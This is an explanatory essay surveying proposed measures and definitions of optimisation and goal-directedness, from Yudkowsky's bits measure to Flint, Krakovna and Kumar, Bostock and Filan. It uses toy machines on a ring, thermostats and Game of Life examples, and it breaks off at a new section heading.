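*How to measure optimisation power* raises the same worry about the phrase "a million random tries". If matching a solution would take that many tries, the solution has about 19.9 bits of optimisation, but this figure isn't rigorous until someone specifies how the tries are randomised.

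"Equally likely" is not always a neutral choice either. Suppose a machine has to cut as small a square as it can from a sheet one metre wide, and it cuts one with sides of 25 centimetres. If all side lengths up to a metre are equally likely, the chance of a square that small is 1/4, so the machine scores 2 bits. If all areas up to a square metre are equally likely, the chance is 1/16, and the machine scores 4 bits for the same square. Measuring how widely the outcomes are spread, so that a strong optimiser is one whose final state we can predict closely, has the same weakness. The standard measures of spread for continuous quantities depend either on the coordinates or on a further choice of reference measure.

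Another commenter was troubled by how the score depends on surroundings. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we count all possible outcomes equally, the taco gets the same score in both places, which doesn't seem to reflect the difference in difficulty. If we use realistic defaults, the chance of doing at least this well without trying might be 1/2 in Berkeley and 1/1,024 in the desert, so the same person eating the same taco scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 bits in the desert.

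The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the taco ranks exactly halfway up, the first button scores 10 bits and the second scores 1, although both take a single press. If the default is instead a random press of one of the two buttons, the best world scores only 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

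These results may be right. In 2008, a reader put a similar case to Yudkowsky, arguing that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of the search, which depends on who is searching. Chess might be trivial for a much greater mind. On this view, the button scores are correct, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of skill. The commenter with the tacos wanted to measure how hard a goal is for a given agent in a given environment, and so regarded finding the right default distribution as "the entire problem". Anyone who knew how likely a taco was to turn up in the desert would already have most of the answer.

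The choice of baseline also determines what we credit with the optimisation. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid performs optimisation, given that astronomers can predict its path years in advance. A commenter replied that it does, because there would have been no collision without the asteroid. That deals with the worry about prediction, but it makes the measure very generous. If we rank worlds with a new crater above worlds without one, the asteroid will score higher than most people. The essay also asks whether the Bible optimises or whether the credit belongs to its authors. We can remove either the book or its authors, and each baseline may assign the full difference to what we removed. One commenter saw no contradiction in this, because every link in a chain is wholly responsible for the chain holding, so the responsibility of ten links adds up to 1,000%.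 It does mean that we can't find the total optimisation in a situation by adding up the scores of its parts.

Finally, the score depends on when we measure the state. A counter that starts on cell 1 with five moves remaining is on cell 4 after three moves and on cell 6 after five, so its score falls from 3 bits to 0.7 bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds no natural rule for choosing the moment. Scoring a run by its best state rewards a machine that reaches the target just once, while scoring it by its worst state rewards one that merely avoids getting worse. We cannot average the ranks over time either, because a ranking shows only which of two states is better, not by how much.

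### Would a better formula help?

A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another, which is a weakness in its own right. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. To record such differences, we need a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair explained why an agent would need one. Suppose an agent ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best, and must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which it should take. Altair himself studies deterministic systems, where a ranking has been enough.

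Utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit, much like temperatures. If we double all the numbers or add ten to each, they represent the same preferences, so a measure of optimisation should not change either. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They then split up the expected utility of the default and worked out the share due to the actual outcome and any others that match or beat it. They rejected this because it is too sensitive to the worst outcome, even one that cannot occur. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the best one scores about 0.6 bits. If we add an outcome worth −1,000 and give it probability zero, the score becomes about 1.6, although nothing that can happen has changed. (Their post describes the effect as a fall to arbitrarily low values. The formula in fact makes the score rise towards the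 one that the ranking alone would give.)

They also examined Wentworth's method for turning a utility function into a probability distribution, in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but the bits are just units of utility, so doubling the utilities also doubles the difference in bits between two actions.

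Three months later the pair made their requirements precise. The score should depend on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and the utility function, and it should meet these conditions:

- Small changes in any of the three produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
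- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores.
- The measure is interesting and not weird.

They proved that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. The argument is short. By the coin-toss condition, the score of any action is an average of scores for single outcomes, so the measure assigns a number to each outcome, just as a utility function does. Because higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, these numbers rank all gambles in the same order as the original utilities. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two utility functions which agree on all gambles differ only in their zero and unit. The zero condition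 then fixes the zero at the default's expected utility, and we are left with

score = k × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default)

where k is positive and makes the units cancel. We could, for example, divide by the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

The impossibility that people attribute to this result depends on the seventh condition, which is a matter of judgement. The pair wanted a measure that would give new insight, as Shannon's measure of information did, and rescaled expected utility doesn't. They admitted that k might depend on the default and the utilities in a subtle and illuminating way, and they regarded the theorem as moderately strong evidence against finding a good measure of this kind.

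Yudkowsky's measure breaks several of the conditions, as expected of a measure built for rankings. Suppose there are three equally likely default outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that tosses a coin between the 0 and the 4 has an expected utility of only 2, but it averages 0.79 bits because the best outcome is rare by default and so scores highly.

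Dropping the coin-toss condition makes room for a measure proposed by Scott Garrabrant. He defines the optimisation in an action as the smallest change to the default distribution that would have achieved an equally good expected result, so a large but wasteful change doesn't count as more optimisation. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, and showed that the proposal meets the other five formal conditions when they add a matching rule for losses. In the form they chose, certain arrival on cell 4 requires an infinite change to a uniform default, but with the two distributions swapped in the formula, it requires 3 bits. Both versions still need someone to supply the default distribution.

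The zero condition does matter for the ring. Let a cell's utility be 4 for cell 4 and one less for each step away from it, so that a token placed at random and left alone has an expected utility of 2. Over all eight starts, the counter puts the token on each cell exactly once, so on average it does no better than no machine. It still averages 0.95 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but scores zero on rescaled expected utility, which uses the gap of 4 between the best and worst cells as its unit. The seeker averages 3 bits on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The two machines still tie on both measures for the single run from cell 1, and their scores differ only when the other seven starts are included.

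## Can robustness to disturbance explain goal-directedness?

Scores for the single run from cell 1 cannot distinguish the seeker from the counter, but their responses to a push can. Suppose the token has gone from cell 1 to cell 3 in two moves, and someone then pushes it to cell 7. The seeker moves it through cells 6 and 5 to cell 4. The counter has one move left, so it moves the token to cell 0 and stops. On a robustness account, the seeker's aim consists in this difference, because a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same target from many starting points and despite perturbations, which are changes to its state caused by something outside it.

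### From feedback to plasticity

The idea took its modern form during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful when it tends towards a final condition in which the system has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. This wording causes trouble when the object doesn't exist. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct a movement while it is under way. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but a frog striking at a fly does not, because it gets no signal from the fly in time to alter the strike.

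The seeker resembles the torpedo because it responds to the token's cell before every move. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw no conflict between this kind of purpose and determinism. The torpedo's path follows from its earlier state and the laws of physics, just as a falling stone's path does.

Feedback does not guarantee good steering, because a system can overcorrect. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes patients with damage to the cerebellum whose hands swing more and more wildly as they lift a glass of water. Feedback may not be necessary for goal-directedness either, since a frog seems to aim at a fly even though it gets no feedback once its strike has begun.

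In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff defined "directive correlation" in a way that includes the frog. A response and the circumstances it has to fit are directively correlated if an earlier variable affects both, and they would match across a whole range of that variable's possible values. The fly's position just before the strike affects both where the fly will be a moment later and where the tongue goes. If the fly had been further to the left, both would have been different, and the tongue would still have hit it. On the ring, the starting cell affects both which moves would bring the token to cell 4 and which moves the seeker makes, whereas the counter makes the same three moves from every cell. Sommerhoff's definition refers explicitly to possible values, so whether a single strike satisfies it depends partly on what would have happened if the fly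 had been somewhere else.

R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called the corresponding property plasticity: an animal can reach its goal under a variety of circumstances, by a different causal chain in each. He argued that knowing about plasticity is useful when we have learned of it from experience. If we have found that a cat gets home from anywhere in the village, we can predict that it will get home tonight without knowing its route. But if we had worked out the range of successful starts from the laws, we would already have the routes, and mentioning the goal would add little. This is close to Yudkowsky's remark about the mind that has no need to talk about human aims. Braithwaite's point concerns when goals are useful in an explanation, but the range of starts is the same however we learn about it.

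A marble in a bowl is a problem for all of this, because it too reaches the bottom from many starting points. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude it in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and *Teleology Revisited* (1977). He held that in a goal-directed system, a change in one variable that threatens the goal state brings about a compensating change in another. The two variables must also be independent, meaning that at a given moment either could have any of its values whatever the value of the other. Body temperature and sweating meet this condition, because a hot body normally sweats but it is possible for one not to. The marble fails it because the force that pulls it back depends directly on its distance from the bottom.

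Whether variables are independent depends partly on how we choose them. If we treat the bowl's slope as a variable, the marble's distance from the bottom no longer determines the force on it. *Defining optimization* avoids this problem by counting every system with an attractor, including the marble in its bowl, as an optimiser, and treating agents as a more interesting subset.

The biologist Daniel McShea distinguished persistence from plasticity, which earlier writers had often conflated. *Upper-directed systems* (2012) defines persistence as the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that path from different starting points. Pushing the token to cell 7 halfway through a run tests the seeker's persistence, while starting a new run there tests its plasticity. McShea also argued that both properties typically come from a larger structure around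 the system. A bacterium can go off course and still reach food because the chemical gradient that guides it extends well beyond the bacterium. If McShea is right, a system can be robust without containing anything much like a goal.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) brings this tradition into AI safety research using the language of dynamical systems. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The seeker's target set contains only cell 4, and its basin contains all eight cells. Flint counts the optimiser and what it acts on as one system, which here includes both the token and the levers.

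He compares such systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many features of the system we can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car can cope if we move it to another street but not if we scramble the memory that holds its code. Duality is how well we can distinguish the engine of optimisation from its object. We can easily distinguish a robot from the vase it moves, but we can't divide a growing tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

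A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target that it reaches just as well. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells will make it move the vase to a different spot. No such change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because retargeting it would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. The counter shows why retargetability isn't sufficient for goal-directedness by itself. An extra move sends its token from cell 1 to cell 5 instead of cell 4, but the machine still doesn't tend to correct for a push.

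Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps a current guess, x, and tries to reduce an objective that is zero when x² = 2:

objective = (x² − 2)²

slope = 4x(x² − 2)

next guess = x − 0.001 × slope

If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004. The guesses then rise slowly towards 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall slowly towards the same answer. Flint points out that this is unusual. In most programs, overwriting a variable partway through either has no effect, because the program no longer uses that variable, or causes a crash or a wrong answer.

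Flint claims that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent, but the version he prints does not. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the slope is 4, and the guesses head for −1.41421, where the objective is also zero. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots so far that the guesses grow without limit. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin of attraction has a rim, and the rim for this program is rather complicated. The test also doesn't suit every program that finds a minimum. A program that solved for the answer algebraically would have no running guess to overwrite, though it would surely be optimising in the ordinary sense.

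Flint gives billiard balls and satellites as examples of systems that do not optimise. If we nudge one ball while the others are bouncing around the table, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite is not chaotic, but if we nudge it, it follows a new orbit and never returns to the old one. (This is inconsistent with Flint's later use of a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that draws in nearby paths.) He regards the difference between these systems and optimising ones as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley can recover from a change of position but not from a barrier across the slope. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the whole system can recover from the barrier too, although a single wrong bit in the robot's memory may now make it fail.

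Flint does not say that all optimising systems are goal-directed. A reviewer commenting beneath his essay objects that he never explains the difference, and proposes that an agent must also be able to learn. The agent must be able to steer any of a large class of worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, the reviewer argues, a theory of dangerous optimisers would have to cover pandemics and global warming as well as AI.

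The seeker would fail this test. Suppose someone has wired its motor backwards, so that every clockwise command moves the token anticlockwise and vice versa. From cell 3, the token travels through 2, 1 and 0 to 7, then shuttles between 0 and 7 forever. A machine that could learn would detect that it was getting further from cell 4 and reverse its commands. But this requirement broadens robustness without replacing it, since we still have to ask how the machine would behave in worlds other than the actual one.

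### Does the definition need perturbations?

The same review notes that half of Flint's definition is redundant, because the clause about perturbations adds nothing to the clause about starting points. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system will still go to the target, since every state in the basin leads there by definition. This holds on the ring because the seeker's rule doesn't depend on how the token reached its cell. A token pushed to cell 7 has the same future as one that started there, so McShea's two properties coincide.

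The counter's complete state includes the number of moves left, so starting on cell 7 with three moves left is different from arriving there with one. If the number of moves left can be anything from zero to three, there are 32 states. Four of them lead to the token resting on cell 4: cell 4 with no moves left, cell 3 with one, cell 2 with two, and cell 1 with three. The counter therefore has a target with a basin four times its size, while the seeker's basin is eight times the size of its target. This difference is surprisingly small, given that only the seeker seems to be aiming.

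The difference between the seeker and the counter becomes much larger if we consider only pushes that change the token's position. The seeker recovers from all of them and the counter from none. To keep the counter on course, we would have to move the token back one cell and also give the counter an extra move. Billiard balls have the same kind of hidden robustness, since a ball that starts a little further back with a little more speed can stop in the same place. Flint's claim that a billiard table has no robust dimensions is therefore true only if we change position and speed separately. A robustness account needs to specify both the size of the basin and which changes a system must withstand, and a ring, a valley or a billiard table does not itself determine which changes those are.

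### Do the disturbances have to happen?

Perhaps we can avoid unrealised alternatives by considering only disturbances that actually occur. If someone actually pushes the token to cell 7 and the seeker brings it to cell 4, the push and the recovery are both part of the actual history. We can say that the seeker corrected a disturbance without mentioning any other world. Most of our evidence about animals is like this. In one of Flint's examples, someone moves a sleeping dog, and it still finds its water bowl when it wakes up.

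A few such recoveries can mislead us. Suppose the counter moves the token from cell 1 to cell 2, someone pushes it to cell 6, the counter moves it to cell 7, someone pushes it to cell 3, and the counter's last move takes it to cell 4. The machine has "recovered" from two disturbances by luck. If each run included a push to a random cell just before the last move, the counter would end on cell 4 in one run out of eight, and it would do so ten times in a row about once in a billion attempts. A long history of varied disturbances can therefore be excellent evidence, but an undisturbed run provides none.

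However, it would be odd if having a goal meant having recovered from actual disturbances. Two identically built seekers could then differ in whether they had a goal because only one had been disturbed. A seeker that had never been disturbed would gain a goal when it first recovered from a bump. But we would expect it to recover from that bump, presumably because of something that was already true of it.

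The full basin doesn't have this problem, because it is a fact about the laws over a space of states. The seeker's rule takes a token on cell 7 to cell 6 whether or not any token is ever on cell 7. Nobody has to push the token there, and we need neither chance nor an ignorant observer. But we do need the other seven states, and at most a few of them occur in any one run. We also have to decide how large the space is. If it includes every arrangement of the machine's atoms, nearly all of its states contain no seeker. Flint likewise accepts that his team of house-builders won't produce a house if their atoms are scrambled thoroughly enough.

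Actual disturbances can provide evidence that a system is robust, but its robustness also includes how it would respond to disturbances that never happen. Someone who rejects all facts about unrealised states can describe the pushes and recoveries in the seeker's history, but cannot explain why a seeker that was never disturbed should count as aiming at cell 4.

### What a single trajectory can show

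In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair says his work differs from Flint's because he studies deterministic systems, where there is "just a single trajectory" and no question of how often something happens. If optimisation is movement up an ordering, we need only the ordering and the states the system actually passes through, not other runs. *Order-theoretic optimization* reduces the requirement to two orderings, one that ranks the states and one that orders moments in time. With these, we can say whether a trajectory is rising, but usually not whether it is rising more strongly than another, unless we add something like a probability measure or a utility function.

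Altair brings in probabilities in his introductory *Draft*. He gives each state a score in bits, much as Yudkowsky does, and subtracts the score at the start of a run from the score at the end. Cell 1 scores about 0.2 bits and cell 4 scores 3, so the token gains about 2.8 bits by moving from cell 1 to cell 4, whichever machine moves it. We can see from the single trajectory that the token rose in the ranking, but not what would have happened after a push.

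It also leaves open which ranking to use, since any trajectory rises in a ranking that puts its last state at the top. In a *Draft* on detecting optimisation, Altair compares this to a coin that comes up heads 20 times in a row. Every sequence of 20 tosses is equally likely if the coin is fair, but this one has a short description, which makes a biased coin a serious possibility. He suggests likewise suspecting optimisation when a system reaches a state with an unusually short description. This may help with a field of corn or a row of houses, but not with the ring, where "cell 4" is no shorter than "cell 6". Altair also recommends checking whether the process still reaches its target in other environments, which again depends on other runs.

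Altair reads Flint's measure as already including counterfactual alternatives. In a comment on baselines, he notes that we often judge an optimiser by imagining the situation without it, and that doing this in general would first require a way to detect agents, so that we knew what to remove. On his reading, Flint's framework avoids this by averaging the optimisation of every possible trajectory and comparing the system in question with that average. The average includes the optimiser, but it also includes so many ordinary trajectories that the optimiser hardly affects it.

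This depends on which states we average over. Altair's *Draft* on tools for measuring optimisation gives a formula that subtracts the average gain in bits over a set of starting states from the gain in a given run. Let the set be the eight cells of the ring. The seeker gains about 2 bits on average, so its run from cell 1 scores only about 0.75. The counter ends on each cell exactly once, so it gains nothing on average, and its run from cell 1 scores the full 2.8. The formula favours the counter because it measures how exceptional a run is for its own machine, and the seeker routinely brings the token to cell 4. To get the result Altair wants, we would have to average over a much larger set of states, most of which contain no seeker.

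### What can disturb a closed universe?

Flint's definition applies to physically closed systems, but in his examples people disturb the system from outside. He seals his house-builders in a chamber with food, lights and bricks, then imagines someone entering at night to remove a wall. We can close the system again by counting the intruder as part of it. But, as with interventions, nobody is outside the system when it is the whole universe, so a perturbation must be either a different complete state of the universe or something that one part of the universe does to another.

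Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar developed the second option in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, runs on an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Each board therefore has exactly one future, and the rules don't distinguish between an agent and its surroundings.

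Krakovna and Kumar draw the line themselves, with an operation that they call instantiation. It pastes a finite pattern, the supposed agent, into a context, which is the rest of the board. By default it overwrites the cells that the pattern occupies and a border one cell wide. By pasting the same pattern into many contexts, we get many boards, each with its own single future. They define robustness as follows:

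A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if, for every context in the set, the resulting board has that property at some point.

In their view, the question "What would this agent do in a different context?" is meaningless in a deterministic world without boundaries until we supply an operation of this kind. The basin of attraction is then the largest set of contexts in which the pattern is robust for the property.

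Disturbances can now come from inside the world. In Life, a glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. If the context includes a glider that will hit the agent after 50 steps, the collision disturbs the agent without breaking any rule. Krakovna and Kumar call this an embedded perturbation. A reader suggested that we can always turn an outside disturbance into an embedded one by enlarging the world to include the experimenter. Krakovna and Kumar replied that there are probably exceptions. In Life there certainly are, because some boards, called Gardens of Eden, cannot arise from any earlier board. An outside intervention could therefore produce a board that no glider could. The push to cell 7 is a similar case if the ring is the whole world, since the seeker's rule alone cannot put the token there after two moves.

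Embedded perturbations show that a deterministic world can disturb its own parts. But a claim that a pattern is robust covers a set of starting boards, and a world starts from only one. An endless board is a partial exception, because the same pattern may occur on it in many places with different surroundings, and those surroundings would be actual rather than counterfactual.

Some of Flint's examples have counterparts in Life. A block, which is four live cells in a square, stays as it is but does not recover from damage, like a bottle cap that keeps water in place. A glider is like a satellite, because a disturbance can change its direction and it never returns to its old path. An eater corresponds to the ball in a valley. It can absorb an approaching glider and return to its original shape, leaving the rest of the board empty. Altair corrected the original claim that an eater survives any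 pattern travelling towards it. An eater can survive gliders on a particular diagonal, and perhaps only if they arrive at the right point in their cycle.

The test world also exposed a weakness in the definition. Many small groups of live cells die out without any help. An eater on the same board still counts as robust for the property "nothing left but the eater", even though they would have vanished without it. Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimising system because stray cells disappear from it. They withdrew the example after realising that stray cells also disappear from the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

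A reader accepted the result and offered a larger version of it. Two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, whatever people on Earth do. The universe therefore reaches the state "those planets have collided" from a wide range of starting points, which may be a reasonable thing to say about the universe as a whole. But if we take humanity as the pattern and include the planets in every context, humanity is robust for the collision, and nobody would say that humanity is aiming at it.

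Altair's *Draft* on measurement tools suggests damaging the parts of a system one by one to find out which part is responsible for the optimisation. With a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, one would flip a single cell of the board, run Life for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. He expects most flips to make almost no difference or to stop production almost completely, though he had not run the experiment. The optimiser is located in the cells whose alteration destroys the optimisation. There are exceptions, because altering some blank cells could create a pattern that flies into the gun and breaks it, and we wouldn't want to say that those cells had been part of the optimiser.

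Robustness can also conflict with retargetability. Krakovna and Kumar discuss a machine in Life that computes whatever its input tape specifies. Changing the tape is an easy way to give the machine a new target, but a stray glider could change the tape too. More generally, the easier a system is to redirect, the more disturbances may redirect it by accident.

### Freezing the part that responds

In *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way* (2022), a series of LessWrong posts, J Bostock proposed a measure that addresses the question of responsibility and uses much smaller departures from the actual history. Bostock compares how strongly a later variable depends on an earlier one in two situations. In one, some part of the system responds as usual when the earlier variable changes. In the other, we freeze that part, so that it does exactly what it did in the actual run despite the change.

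Take a room whose temperature deviates from the set point. Left to itself, the room keeps 0.9 of any deviation after one step, because a little heat leaks through the walls. A controller adds or removes heat in proportion to the deviation:

next deviation = 0.9 × deviation + heating

heating = −0.7 × deviation

With the controller responding, an extra degree now means an extra 0.2 degrees at the next step. With the heating frozen at its actual value, it means an extra 0.9. We divide the second figure by the first and take the logarithm:

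log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.2) = log₂ 4.5 ≈ 2.17 bits

The controller makes the room 4.5 times less sensitive to disturbance at each step. Over three steps, the factors multiply to about 91 and the bits add up to 6.5. A controller that overcorrects, like the trembling hand with the glass of water, can have a negative score. If the heating were −2.7 times the deviation, an extra degree would become 1.8 degrees in the opposite direction, and the score would be −1 bit.

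The comparison takes its baseline from the actual run, since the frozen heater repeats what the real one did. It therefore doesn't require a default distribution, a ranking of states, or an imagined room without a controller. It also gives people 0 bits for the distant planets' collision, which depends on earlier conditions in the same way whether we let people respond or freeze their actions.

The ring doesn't allow infinitesimal changes, but we can move the token's starting position by one cell, from cell 1 to cell 2. If the seeker responds, the token still ends on cell 4. If we freeze the seeker's moves to those of the actual run, it makes three clockwise moves and the token ends on cell 5. Freezing the counter changes nothing, because it never responded to the token. The seeker's score is infinite and the counter's is 0 bits. A frozen seeker is a counter, since both machines made the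 same moves in the run from cell 1, so the measure isolates the dependence of the seeker's moves on where the token is.

Bostock's measure still uses counterfactuals, because the extra degree and the frozen heater need never occur. Both are interventions in Pearl and Woodward's sense, and they make sense only if we can hold one part of the system fixed while another varies. This was Nagel's condition of independence. We can freeze a heater's output while warming the room, but it is much less clear that we can freeze the force on a marble while moving the marble. The measure therefore applies most naturally to the systems Nagel wanted to count as goal-directed.

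The measure also does not identify a target, because it records only that differences shrink. Two controllers with different set points can have the same score. And because the measure covers only small changes around the actual run, it does not show how far the basin extends. Near the square root of two, Flint's program reduces a deviation to 0.984 of its size at each step, whereas the deviation would stay the same size if the correction were frozen. This gives a score of about 0.023 bits per step, which would be the same even if the program failed for every guess below 1.3.

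## Which cases do these tests get wrong, and do tests of why a system acts do better?

Bostock's measure freezes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. A cruder test takes the whole system away. Filan states it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* in order to attack it:

A system S optimises for a goal G if and only if G is achieved to a greater degree than it would be without S, or with the parts of S rearranged at random.

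This is a yes-or-no version of the baseline measures, on which something optimises for G if and only if it makes this kind of difference to G. Filan has counterexamples to both the "if" and the "only if".

### Helping without trying

A lid on a bottle of water keeps the water from evaporating or spilling, so by this test it optimises for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay there. We could exclude it by requiring that an optimiser be simpler to describe by its goal than by its physical make-up, since "a rigid cap of this shape" describes the lid very well. But Filan is uneasy about this because some programs optimise badly, in complicated ways that we can predict from their code, and he thinks they should still count as optimisers.

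His other example, the human liver, is too complicated for a short physical description. Filan would die and earn nothing without his liver, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do to raise the balance much further. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

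Flint replies to both examples in *The ground of optimization*. The water ends up in the bottle only from states in which it is already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. If someone moves a water molecule out of the bottle, it has no tendency to return. This seems right, and it suggests that we would have much more reason to call a lid an optimiser if it had small arms and used them to screw itself back on and recover any spilt water.

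Flint accepts that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles. But he thinks asking whether the person's liver does the optimising is a mistake, like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd verdict about the liver, but it gives up a question that often has a good answer. When a robot moves a vase, for example, Flint himself identifies the robot as the engine of optimisation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that he leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. They doubt that retargetability can settle this, because intervening on almost any part will change the outcome.

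### Trying without helping

The Go player is a counterexample to the other claim. She imagines what would follow from various moves and plays the ones that make a win more likely. Unknown to her, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind her, and he will take over if she starts playing very badly, dies or vanishes. Suppose that she wins 70% of her games, that Shin would win 99% of them, and that an empty chair would win none. Her presence then makes the following difference to her side's chances:

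Shin elsewhere: 70% − 0% = +70 points

Shin behind her: 70% − 99% = −29 points

According to the test, she is optimising for a win only when Shin is elsewhere, but her thoughts and moves are the same in both cases.

We can build a similar case on the ring by adding a second seeker that starts only if the first is missing or broken. The token then reaches cell 4 with or without the first seeker, so the first seeker fails the test even though we have not changed it.

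Filan suggests that Flint's definition handles the Go case, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. It does handle the room as a whole, which tends towards a win for the player's side. But the room would have the same tendency if the player placed stones at random, because Shin would step in. So we can't use the definition to tell whether she is trying to win, just as we couldn't use it to tell what the liver was doing.

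A reply under Filan's post proposes attributing a narrower goal to her. If she wanted her side to win by any means, doing anything other than letting Shin play would be a failure of optimisation. Perhaps she instead wants to win by herself, or to have fun. We could take this too far and say that everyone optimises for doing exactly what they do, so the reply also requires goals to be simple in some background language.

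"Winning by herself" gives the right verdict, because she can't win by herself if she isn't there. But suppose she is playing for a team and cares only about the team's result. She would give up her seat if she knew about Shin. Her goal is the broad one, and she is pursuing it as well as she knows how, but she still fails the test.

Narrowing the goal so that it mentions the system also brings back the earlier counterexamples, because the system then passes too easily. "Water that this lid keeps in" and "money earned with this liver's help" are about as simple as "a win by this player", and removing the lid or the liver would prevent them. The person who replied to Filan admits that the approach has trouble with mistaken agents, such as a player who doesn't know that Shin is there, and suggests considering the situation in terms of the agent's own concepts and beliefs.

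### Tests that change their subject

In the Go case, carrying out the test brings in Shin, who spoils the result. Philosophers have found the same problem with dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or electrically live. On a simple analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that detects contact and instantly changes the wire. It can make a dead wire live on contact, so the wire passes the test although it isn't live beforehand. It can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever anything touches it.

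In his response, *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis describes a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anyone struck it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so it should be as fragile as they are. Lewis therefore holds its relevant inner structure fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property (one that does not depend on its surroundings) that, together with the blow, would cause it to break if someone struck it and it kept that property for long enough.

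Robustness tests need a similar repair. If a guard will jam the seeker's levers whenever anyone pushes the token, the seeker can no longer recover from a push, even though the guard never acts during the run from cell 1. If a different guard will put the counter's token back where it was after any push, the counter gets the token from cell 1 to cell 4 despite disturbances. To test the machines themselves, we have to ask how their levers would respond if the guards did nothing. For the Go player, we keep her way of thinking the same, leave Shin out, and ask which moves she would choose in other positions.

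A test of the intrinsic mechanism therefore gets the Go case right, but it has trouble with what philosophers call masking, where the structure stays the same while something else blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. To allow for this, we have to add the condition that nothing interferes, and then distinguish interference from the mechanism itself. For instance, the chip in Alice's brain is inside her skull, and if we count it as part of her, her inner structure guarantees that she will shoot no matter what she decides.

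What is inside a system may also not be enough to determine its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they conclude that the environment partly defines its goal. Similarly, the seeker's levers bring the token to cell 4 only if its motor is wired the right way round. Even this test relies on counterfactuals.

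### Searching for something that isn't there

Some goals have no object in the actual world. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who had defined purpose by a relation to another object or event. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole can't be tending towards a relation with the mouse, because there is no mouse.

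A searcher is built to move a token clockwise around a ring until it reaches a marked cell, but this ring has no marks. The token goes round forever, as it would with a machine built only to move it in circles. The searcher has no target set to converge on, so it fails the convergence test. It also fails the difference-making test, because removing it would not affect whether the token reaches a mark. Unlike the circling machine, however, the searcher would stop if it found a mark. We could not discover this by moving the token to other cells, because we would have to add a mark to the ring.

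Psychologists use unattainable goals to measure motivation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which people try to make words from sets of letters, and some sets contain no word. How long people persist is a sign of how goal-directed they are.

### Would the system adapt?

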